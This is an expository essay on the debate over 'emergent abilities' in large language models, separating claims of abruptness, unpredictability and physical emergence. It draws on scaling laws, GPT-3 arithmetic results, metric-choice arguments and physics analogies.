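# Discontinuity, unpredictability and emergence as distinct claims about AI abilities

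## Training loss, test scores and the several meanings of "emergent"

Large language models are AI systems that learn to continue text. Bigger models have repeatedly been able to do things that smaller models of the same design could not, such as adding three-digit numbers or passing multiple-choice exams in law and history. Since 2022 many researchers have called these "emergent abilities". The phrase tends to imply that the ability arrived suddenly, that nobody could have foreseen it, and that it is emergent in something like the physicist's sense, where a large collection of parts follows laws of its own. Each of these three claims can be true while the others are false. The difference matters because a common worry about AI is that a company may put a dangerous model to use without knowing what it can do.

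The debate arose from a mismatch between the loss that developers track while training models and those models' test scores.

### Loss, scale and scaling laws

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The loss is the average penalty the model still pays for giving that token too little. For a text of $T$ tokens,

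$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

so a token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.6. Lower is better. A model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that guessed blindly would have a loss of about 10.8.

That is the vocabulary size which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used when they trained a long series of models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion. They varied what people now call scale: the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. As long as the other two were not the bottleneck, the loss fell along a simple curve in each. For the number of parameters $N$ the fit was

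$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The loss falls slowly but very regularly as parameters are added. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives roughly 2.3, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten. Halving the loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters.

A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Newer versions usually add a floor below which the loss cannot go, as does the textbook treatment *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). It also warns that the slope differs between experimental settings, so a scaling law is a local fit and not a theorem. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still considered it an open question why the loss should follow a power law at all. Even so, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown,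 Mann and colleagues, 2020) extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude of computation with OpenAI's GPT-3 and found only a slight departure from it, if any.

### Benchmarks, metrics and three-digit addition

The loss is an average over everything in a text, including punctuation, so it does not show whether a model can add. To test that, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems, and a metric, which is the rule for turning the model's outputs into a score. Metrics differ in what they reward. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, the usual metric is the share of correct choices, and blind guessing earns 25%. For translation, a metric may give partial credit for overlap with a reference text. For arithmetic, the usual metric is exact match. If the question is 556 plus 497, only 1053 earns a point, and any other answer earns zero, even one as close as 1054.

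Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design on 300 billion tokens each, the largest of which was GPT-3. They wrote 2,000 addition problems with numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999 and scored the answers by exact match. Each prompt opened with 50 solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting, which does not change the model's parameters. The table shows the results alongside the same models' few-shot scores on TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions.

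| Parameters | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 71.2% |

Trivia scores improve with each increase in model size. Addition scores barely change across six models and a fiftyfold increase in size, then rise sharply. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 of the 2,000 problems right, the 13-billion-parameter model 168, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about 1,600. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the last increase in size should have cut the loss by roughly 18%, which gives no indication of a tenfold jump in addition. Some researchers argue that exact-match scoring creates the jump, as discussed below. The table also has no model between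 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it cannot show where in that range the score rose, or how steeply.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the three-digit sums, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the 2,000 test problems and found 17. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was miscalculating rather than misremembering. Its score also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-3 got 34.2% of the problems right with no solved examples in the prompt and 65.5% with one. The claim that GPT-3 can add three-digit numbers is therefore a claim about GPT-3 under a particular prompt.

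*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before any instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic, and they scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. The change in addition ability between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters in 2020 was therefore specific to that family of models, with its data and training recipe, and did not establish a minimum size at which networks can add.

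### How "unpredictably" and "abruptly" came together

Two papers in 2022 turned results like these into a general thesis. In February, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, contrasted the smooth change in loss with the jumps in test scores. It argued that performance on a specific task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly" as models grow. Besides GPT-3's results on addition, it cited Gopher, a DeepMind model family that scored under 30% on a four-option exam at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. It also cited a family of Google models whose success rate on programming problems rose from 6% to 13% when the parameter count doubled. That last jump is fairly small, although the curve had been nearly flat for two orders of magnitude before it.

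Ganguli and colleagues' explanation was that any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change fast while overall performance changes slowly. They compared this to the weather, where a given day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. This seems right as an account of how smooth loss and jumpy scores can coexist. But the comparison is about predictability, and they used it to explain why abilities appear abruptly. An event can be abrupt and still predictable, as a sunrise is, so they were already starting to conflate two different claims.

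*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, June 2022) established the terminology. Wei and colleagues trained no new models, but collected published results and grouped them under one name. They define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude from this that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted" simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

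Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, but it does not follow that such abilities are unpredictable. Suppose a small model scores 5% on a test, and scores rise to 20%, 35% and 50% with each tenfold increase in size. If getting half the problems right counts as having the ability, only the largest model has it, so the ability is emergent by this definition. Yet extending the trend in the first three scores would have predicted the fourth. The claim of unpredictability depends on the shape of the curve, which the definition does not specify. In the typical curve that Wei and colleagues describe a few lines later, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above random. Extending the flat part of that curve would not predict the climb.

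In practice they did go by the shape of the performance curve. They sorted by hand the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced benchmark, and separated "smoothly increasing" tasks from emergent ones. They acknowledged that this took judgement because "near-random" has no sharp boundary, and said that two co-authors had to agree on every task labelled emergent.

Even a long flat stretch in a curve shows only that extending the same score on the same metric fails as a forecasting method. A forecaster might instead look at partial credit, easier versions of the task, or the loss on the correct answers. Wei and colleagues examined the loss for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved steadily among smaller models whose scores were still close to random, so those models were getting better in a way the score did not show. They added that this did not let them predict the scale at which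 the score would start to rise sharply. That was a fair report of what they had not managed to do in 2022, but others might manage it with more data. Elsewhere the paper omits this qualification, and its abstract refers to "an unpredictable phenomenon" without specifying a method or a forecaster.

One good example of a failed forecast comes from a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and proposed a different kind of model as the remedy. Google then built PaLM without such a redesign, and at 540 billion parameters it scored above chance. Experts who had seen the performance curves were wrong about what more scale would do. This is direct evidence for unpredictability, and it doesn't depend on how "emergent" is defined.

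The discussion section adds another meaning of "unpredictable", which is that nobody deliberately includes these tasks in training and nobody knows the full list of tasks a model can do. This differs from not knowing when a score on a known test will rise. A developer could forecast every existing benchmark perfectly and still not know what else to test for.

Besides claiming that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably, the paper claims that they mark a change in kind. It opens with a broader definition, "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", and traces it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. It also calls the sharp rise in a test score a phase transition, a term physicists use for changes such as water freezing. A plot of test scores against computation cannot show whether the appearance of addition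 in GPT-3 has much in common with freezing, because that depends on what happens inside the model.

Wei and colleagues were more careful about thresholds than many who cite them. They wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, and they listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while two larger models, GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter Google model, did not.

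### Other uses of the word

Two years on, Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, went through the research literature and found at least four distinct uses of "emergent":

- An ability the model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for that. An influential 2021 report on foundation models used the word in this way for GPT-3's capacity to pick up a task from a few examples.
- An ability the model learned from its training data. This is close to the opposite, and Rogers and Luccioni suggest that "learned" would do.
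- An ability that small models lack and large models have, as in Wei and colleagues' definition.
- An ability of that sort whose arrival is also sharp and unforeseeable. The wording comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who set the claim out in 2023 in order to dispute it.

The "nobody trained it for that" use itself has two meanings. It may mean that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability, or only that the developers did not know the relevant data was there. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that the first has ever happened, and they point out that researchers have no method for tracing an output back to everything in the data that might have supported it. ChatGPT's plausible-looking chess moves illustrate the second, and are unsurprising given how many game records are on the Web. Rogers and Luccioni remark that emergence in this second sense makes training "a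 very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". That is a fair complaint about terminology, but someone about to release a model would still want to know about such an ability, whatever its source.

"Emergent" seems most often to mean that an ability appears suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) examines a survey of around 100 papers, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti and colleagues, 2025), and reports that most of those papers equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities as models or datasets grow. But Berti and colleagues found the papers by searching Google Scholar for "Emergent Abilities" together with "Large Language model". That search will mostly catch people who took the phrase from Wei and colleagues, and miss those who study emergence under another name.

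*Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, puts the citations of Wei and colleagues' paper at more than 5,500. The paper's definition of emergent abilities did not include the word "suddenly", but it has changed as others have repeated it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the paper for the definition and describes emergent abilities as capabilities that smaller models lack and that "appear suddenly" past a certain threshold of size or computation.

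## Three claims about a new ability, and why none implies another

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that "emergent" abilities, meaning sharp and unpredictable ones, disappear under a different metric. This leaves it unclear whether the sharpness or the unpredictability has disappeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents their argument first as an objection to the suddenness of new abilities, and in the next sentence as a reason to think that emergent abilities might be a mirage. Each claim needs to be stated separately, with the details that people usually leave out, so that one isn't mistaken for another.

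### What each claim has to specify

Abruptness means that an ability goes from near absent to well established over a small range of scale or time. Whether a change counts as abrupt depends on the metric, the quantity on the horizontal axis, and which models were tested. For three-digit addition, a complete claim of abruptness would be that the GPT-3 family, scored by exact match with 50 solved examples in the prompt, went from under 10% to over 80% correct within a thirteenfold increase in parameters.

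Most of the debate has been about the metric, but the axis also affects how sudden an improvement looks. Researchers usually plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. On that axis, GPT-3's addition scores stay flat for a bit more than half the width of the plot and then rise steeply. On an ordinary axis, the six smallest models fall within the first 4% of the width, and the score climbs over the remaining 96%. Both plots are accurate, but the logarithmic one suits a company deciding how many times more to spend on its next model. Distance along it also roughly tracks time, as long as companies scale up by a similar factor each year.

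The point at which an ability arrives can also depend on whether it is measured in parameters, computation or loss. Wei and colleagues list 26 topics of a multiple-choice exam that DeepMind's Gopher could handle at 280 billion parameters, and 30 that Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, could handle at 70 billion. The two models used about the same amount of computation, so the ability arrived at the same point on that measure despite the fourfold difference in parameters.

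Nobody can show that a rise is narrower than the gap between neighbouring models. Rogers and Luccioni expect that models of intermediate size would reveal a smooth transition, which is plausible but remains a guess until someone trains them. No list of models could establish a discontinuity in the strict sense, with no intermediate values at all, because another model could always be added between two neighbours.

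Unpredictability means that a stated forecaster with stated evidence could not have said when, or at what level, the ability would arrive. A full statement also specifies how far ahead the forecast reaches and how large an error is allowed. "Nobody could have predicted it" specifies none of this. Rogers and Luccioni discuss a contrast that shows why these details matter. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth of the computation, while performance on some BIG-Bench tasks can't be extrapolated across even a twofold increase in scale. The two results differ in the forecaster as well as the task, because OpenAI had chosen its target in advance and worked to make its training predictable, whereas nobody had planned around the BIG-Bench tasks.

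Emergence requires two descriptions of the same system, a detailed one and a summary, plus a rule that turns the detailed one into the summary. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a definition that does without novelty or surprise. Let $a$ be the detailed state of the system, $\Phi$ the summarizing rule, and $E_{\text{micro}}$ and $E_{\text{macro}}$ the laws that carry each description forward in time. The summary description is emergent if

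$$\Phi\big(E_{\text{micro}}(a)\big) = E_{\text{macro}}\big(\Phi(a)\big)$$

at least approximately, and for some range of states. In words, you can run the detailed system forward and then summarize it, or summarize it first and run the summary forward, and you get the same answer. For a gas, the left-hand side means following some $10^{22}$ molecules and averaging at the end. The right-hand side means working with temperature, pressure and a short law. It is remarkable that this ever works, since throwing away most of the information about a system usually ruins any prediction about it.

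The definition contains nothing about speed, and Krakauer and colleagues say explicitly that emergence does not require abrupt change, only a new description that captures how the system is now organized. To apply the definition to a language model, someone would have to propose a summary of what goes on inside the network and show that this summary predicts the model's behaviour.

### The eight combinations

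Three yes-or-no claims can combine in eight ways. If every combination occurs somewhere, in AI or elsewhere, then none of the claims implies another, and knowing whether two of them are true isn't enough to determine whether the third is.

| Case | Abrupt | Unpredictable | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bath filling from a tap | no | no | no |
| A lamp on a timer | yes | no | no |
| The pressure of a gas as it warms | no | no | yes |
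| A running total of many small coin tosses | no | yes | no |
| Water freezing at 0 °C | yes | no | yes |
| The decay of one radioactive atom | yes | yes | no |
| The air temperature a month ahead | no | yes | yes |
| An avalanche in a sandpile | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these verdicts are open to challenge.

Freezing is abrupt when plotted against temperature but gradual when plotted against the heat removed. Turning water at 0 °C into ice requires removing about as much heat as cooling it from 80 °C to 0 °C, and the ice grows steadily as that heat is removed. Even against temperature, the change may not be a discontinuity in the strict sense. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, explain that physicists calculate such changes from a quantity called the free energy, which normally varies without any break when the number of particles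 is finite. A true jump appears only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many particles. A glass of water has finitely many molecules, so by this argument its freezing is extremely steep but not discontinuous.

Whether freezing is predictable also depends on what the water contains. Freezing starts from a tiny crystal. Water that already contains ice freezes predictably at 0 °C, but very clean water can stay liquid far below that until a crystal happens to form. Theory gives the average wait at a given temperature, but the exact moment is random. Purifying the water therefore makes its freezing unpredictable, but no less abrupt or emergent.

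Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies Pythia, a family of openly published research models. It finds that abilities appear abruptly during training, at steps that vary at random, although larger models acquire them faster on average. If that is right, a forecaster could accurately predict how fast models acquire an ability on average but still be far off about when a particular model will acquire it.

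Gas pressure is the clearest case of emergence without discontinuity or unpredictability. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the relative fluctuation in the temperature of $N$ particles as about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is 10% for 100 particles and one part in a hundred billion for $10^{22}$. Temperature becomes a better summary with every particle added, and there is no threshold. Rizi nevertheless likens this to language models that acquire arithmetic only at a sufficient scale, which doesn't fit the formula very well. Rizi also describes a fridge magnet that loses its magnetism at around 450 °C. This is a phase transition, yet the magnetism falls continuously to zero. So the comparison with phase transitions, common in writing about language models, doesn't imply a jump either.

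When someone drops grains onto a sandpile one at a time, most do little, but occasionally one sets off a slide across the whole pile. In the standard computer model, the sizes of the slides follow a statistical pattern that depends little on the details of the rules for single grains, so physicists call the pattern emergent. But the toppling rules in that model involve no chance. Anyone who knew the height of the pile at every point and where the next grain would land could calculate what that grain would do. The slide is unpredictable only for an observer who lacks this information. For a radioactive atom, according to quantum mechanics, no further information would help predict when it will decay. Yet the fraction of a gram of the same substance that will decay within a year is predictable to many decimal places.

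Whether the weather is predictable depends on how much error we allow. Nobody can forecast the noon temperature a month ahead to within a degree or two, but the seasonal average is often within ten degrees of it.

The coin tosses are the weakest case. Suppose each toss wins or loses a dollar. The total moves in small steps and is unpredictable, since the best available forecast of its value after 10,000 tosses is zero, give or take about $200. But Carroll and Parola would probably call it emergent, because its future depends only on its present value and the coming tosses, not on the order of the earlier ones. They count the Earth's centre of mass as emergent, and it is also just a weighted average over parts. One of the four examples of emergence in Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011) is the method from probability theory that explains why a roulette wheel gives nearly even odds however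 the croupier spins it.

The table uses a stricter standard, which requires the summary to be a different kind of quantity from those that describe the parts. Pressure meets this standard because a single molecule has no pressure. A sum of money made of smaller sums doesn't, and neither does a bath of water made of litres. Under the wider standard, both would count as emergent, so the table would need other examples. A lamp on a dimmer that a stranger turns up slowly, at an hour nobody else knows, could replace the coins, and a stone coasting through empty space could replace the bath. These examples work only if the lamp and the stone are each treated as a single thing, as the table already treats the lamp on a timer, because a lamp described as a collection of atoms is as emergent as a gas.

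### When one claim is evidence for another

None of the claims implies another, but one can be evidence for another. That is probably a large part of why people treat them as the same claim.

Forecasters often do fail to predict abrupt rises. The six smallest models in the GPT-3 family scored between 0.15% and 0.90% on addition. A straight line fitted to those scores against the logarithm of model size predicts about 1.5% for the largest model, and a power law predicts about 4%. The largest model actually scored 80.4%, and the nearly flat scores of the smaller models gave almost no basis for predicting that.

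When scores rise steeply with model size, a mistake about size also causes a larger error in the predicted score. Suppose a forecaster overestimates the size needed for a given score by a factor of 13, and so expects the 175-billion-parameter model to score what the 13-billion-parameter model did. The forecast will be off by about 14 percentage points on TriviaQA, where scores rose steadily, and by 72 on addition.

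So abruptness is good evidence of unpredictability for a forecaster who has only the flat scores, but poor evidence for one who has another measure that starts to move earlier, or who has watched the same ability arrive in a comparable family of models. Similarly, someone who knows the setting on a lamp's timer can predict when the light will come on. Unpredictability is also weak evidence of abruptness, since an unpredictable quantity may well change slowly, as next month's temperature usually does.

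The step from surprise to emergence is shakier. Butterfield and Bouatta do define emergence as behaviour that is novel compared with what one expects, but the expectation usually comes from a theory of the system's parts. They then derive the novel behaviour from that same theory by taking the limit of infinitely many particles, so on their view emergent behaviour can be fully deducible. (Some philosophers define emergence through unpredictability, and for them the two claims can't come apart.)

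Carroll and Parola see a problem with relying on surprise, because somebody may have expected the behaviour. They propose looking instead at the length of the shortest rule that turns the detailed state into the summary. For a gas, that rule is a line of algebra. They contrast this with the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and the only way to define it is more or less to list its cells. They think behaviour of this kind tends to surprise people. If so, surprise is some evidence of emergence when the surprised person knew the parts and their rules well and had thought hard about the consequences.

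Engineers know the arithmetic that each artificial neuron in a language model performs, but they have read almost none of the training data, and their surprise at what a model has learned may only reflect that. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, gives a better reason for surprise, that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. In one experiment Havlík cites, changing a single initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ could have the same effect as randomly choosing all the initial weights again. This makes the details of any one network hard to predict. But such networks also follow smooth scaling laws for loss, so this sensitivity doesn't settle whether an ability is predictable, let alone whether it is emergent.

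People also infer emergence from abruptness, usually by appealing to phase transitions. Krakauer and colleagues give a good counterexample, a computer program that may do nothing useful until its last control loop is in place and then work perfectly, without anything emergent having happened. The updated version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also says that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense, but a few paragraphs later it describes emergent abilities as ones that "appear abruptly when scaling reaches a certain level".

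### The claim that nobody trained the model for it

People often make a fourth claim alongside these three, that the model acquired the ability without being trained for it. Krakauer and colleagues list studies that use "emergent" in this sense for numeracy, analogies and legal reasoning. This claim neither implies the others nor follows from them. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 specifically for trivia quizzes, yet its trivia scores rose smoothly with size. Small networks trained on a single arithmetic task, on the other hand, sometimes master it abruptly, long after they have memorized the training examples. Researchers call this grokking, and Ganguli and colleagues mention it as a parallel to the jumps they saw with scale.

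Finding out whether the training data lacked relevant examples or the developers overlooked them requires searching the data. Translation is the best-studied case. Google's PaLM could translate, although its developers had not deliberately included translation examples. For *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data with software that tags the language of each word and then matches sentences by meaning. They found over 30 million translated sentence pairs, covering English and all 44 other languages they checked. Only 0.34% of the training documents or fragments contained such a pair, which helps explain why nobody had noticed them.

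To test whether the hidden translation pairs mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM without them. At 1 billion parameters, translation from widely used languages into English fell by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. At 8 billion, it fell by only 2 to 3 points in several conditions. The pairs therefore account for a good part of the ability in small models and apparently less in larger ones, though nobody retrained the full 540-billion-parameter model to check.

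Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found much the same in supposedly English-only data. Less than 1% of it was in other languages, but the collections were so large that this still came to hundreds of millions of tokens. The models did better in languages that had more text in the data.

The explanation doesn't always work. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) finds cross-lingual competence in models that each learned from essentially one language. An audit found that stray English made up roughly 0.1% of the training text in the larger collections, which is far too little to explain the result, according to the paper. The collections for rarer languages were less clean. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing an ability without the obvious training data. But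 the audit rules out only foreign text as the source, and the remaining text may still be relevant. French and Russian writers describe the same world, and a model may be able to learn a good deal about how languages correspond from that alone.

The prompt may contain examples of a task even when the training data contain nothing like it. Picking up a task from such examples is called in-context learning, and Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* that it accounts for many supposedly emergent abilities. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the team tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that, without examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two. One of the exceptions relied on memorized knowledge about Hinduism, and the other tested grammar with nonsense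 words. On this account, larger models mostly get better at one general skill, which shows up as dozens of separate abilities.

This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3 solved 34.2% of three-digit sums with no solved examples in the prompt. The survey instead suggests that newer models have made the findings out of date, citing OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. But a high score doesn't show where an ability came from, and OpenAI had trained o3 specifically to reason through problems. Even if Lu and colleagues are right about a given ability, anyone who can write a prompt can include examples in it.

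## Whether abilities appear abruptly

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that test scores such as GPT-3's on three-digit addition rise sharply with model size, but they argue that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers and that the models themselves improve gradually. They support this with a short piece of mathematics and several experiments. Their argument explains many published jumps, but it depends on an assumption about the loss that seems to hold for some abilities and fail for others.

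### How gradual improvement can produce a sudden score

The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that within a family of models the loss per token $\ell$ falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, where $a$ and $c$ are positive constants:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and any smoothly falling loss would serve. Undoing the logarithm in the definition of the loss gives the chance $p$ that the model produces the correct token:

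$$p = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

As models grow, $p$ rises smoothly towards 1, and nothing abrupt has happened yet. Now suppose that the correct answer is $n$ tokens long. If the model has the same chance on every token, and a mistake on one makes a mistake on another no likelier, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{\,n} \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx n(1-p)$$

The number of wrong tokens is roughly what researchers call the token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same models:

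| Chance of each correct token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the second, the model goes from five mistakes to three, and its exact-match score rises by less than three percentage points. Eliminating two more mistakes raises the score by another 32 points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the ability appeared between 0.7 and 0.9.

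The assumption that mistakes are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. When mistakes cluster, exact match is higher than $p^n$ and the distortion is smaller. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, exact match is $p$.

The number of test questions also affects how abrupt an ability looks. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will get none of 100 questions right about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model that can't do the task at all. On 10,000 questions, the first model would get about ten right. A small test therefore makes the curve look flat for smaller models, and having few large models to test makes it look steeper for larger ones.

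Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single letter and there is nothing to multiply. The usual metric gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% on the correct one goes from zero points to one. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, would only move from 0.26 to 0.24. But the average score over a whole test jumps only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

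### What rescoring the models found

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models publicly available from OpenAI in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^n$ predicts.

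This is good evidence that the small models were not at zero, but weaker evidence that improvement was smooth. There are only four points, the last two are 26-fold apart in size, and the set lacks the 13-billion-parameter model, at which Brown and colleagues' scores for three-digit addition began to climb. A model can also improve its edit distance without learning to add. One that has learned only to reply with a number of about the right length will be closer to the correct answer, on average, than one that replies with a word.

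"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" next examines BIG-Bench, which has its own score for sudden improvement. The score is the gap between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical step from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared step), with a minus sign if the family got worse. For Brown and colleagues' models, the score is 321 for three-digit addition and about 7 for TriviaQA. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks, at most 5 showed any sign of sudden improvement. In a separate list of emergent abilities, labelled by hand by Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on them, exact match and the multiple-choice metric accounted for over 92% of cases. The significance of that figure depends on how common the two metrics are across BIG-Bench as a whole, because a metric that most tasks use will turn up in most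 lists of tasks.

BIG-Bench also released the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models. Schaeffer and colleagues picked the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA improved suddenly and rescored them with the Brier score, and the sudden improvements disappeared. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a Brier score can improve even when the model knows no more. With four options, the score adds up the squared errors on all of them, so lower is better. A model that puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others scores 1.02 on average. A model that puts 25% on every option is also guessing, but it scores 0.75. Wei and colleagues had noticed on three multiple-choice tasks that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may therefore be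 a gradual loss of misplaced confidence, with knowledge increasing only in larger models.

In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One family of small networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the "ability to reconstruct" appeared suddenly. They produced the same effect in networks that recognize handwritten characters by giving credit only for several correct answers in a row. A network that is right 60% of the time gets five in a row right 8% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time does so 59% of the time. The choice of metric is therefore enough to produce a curve like the published ones, though the experiments don't establish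 that it did produce them.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between versions of the paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions they stated that language models may still have emergent abilities, and in the later one they added that some may be genuinely abrupt while others come from the metric. People who cite the paper as showing that emergent abilities are a mirage overstate its conclusion.

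### Whether exact success is the right thing to measure

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 plus 23 wants 38. Wei argues that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but that partial credit for it is little evidence of whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. The case for exact match is even clearer for some tasks, such as unscrambling the letters of a word, where Wei and colleagues consider it the only sensible metric because half a word is useless.

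This seems right, but it doesn't conflict with the derivation. In the table above, a user who needs all ten tokens goes from a tool that almost never works to one that usually does, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. Wei argues that the useful result appears abruptly, while Schaeffer and colleagues deny that the model changes abruptly.

How abruptly a model becomes useful also depends on how many attempts the user gets. A model with a 2.8% success rate will produce at least one correct answer in 25 independent attempts about half the time. If the user can easily check answers and try again, the model becomes useful while its single-attempt score is still low.

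The distinction has mattered in policy. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue for regulating the most advanced models partly because specific capabilities can improve "quite suddenly". They mention that this is debated. Their examples, which include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, are sudden changes in what a user gets, whichever account of the model's insides is correct.

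### Logarithmic axes and missing model sizes

Another objection is that the apparent jump comes from the logarithmic horizontal axis. Wei replotted a set of arithmetic results on an ordinary axis and reports that the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still there. The three-digit addition scores support this. The score rises by about 0.1 percentage points per billion parameters up to 6.7 billion, by 1.2 points per billion between 6.7 and 13 billion, and by an average of 0.4 from there to 175 billion. So the curve turns upward at about the same place on either axis, but on the ordinary axis it then flattens, which the logarithmic plot doesn't show. Wei also points out that companies scale up by multiples, which favours the logarithmic axis.

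The objection that there are too few models is harder to answer. Wei, like Rogers and Luccioni, accepts that enough intermediate models would probably turn any jump into a slope. Wei thinks the curve would still be flat for a stretch and then rise. This is a weaker claim than that abilities appear all at once, and it is probably the one that most of the evidence can support.

Wei adds a different kind of example, in which asking a model to reason step by step makes small models worse at some problems and large models much better. This is a qualitative difference, but it needn't involve anything abrupt. If accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning rises smoothly but at different rates, the two curves will cross at some model size, and the advice to users will reverse there.

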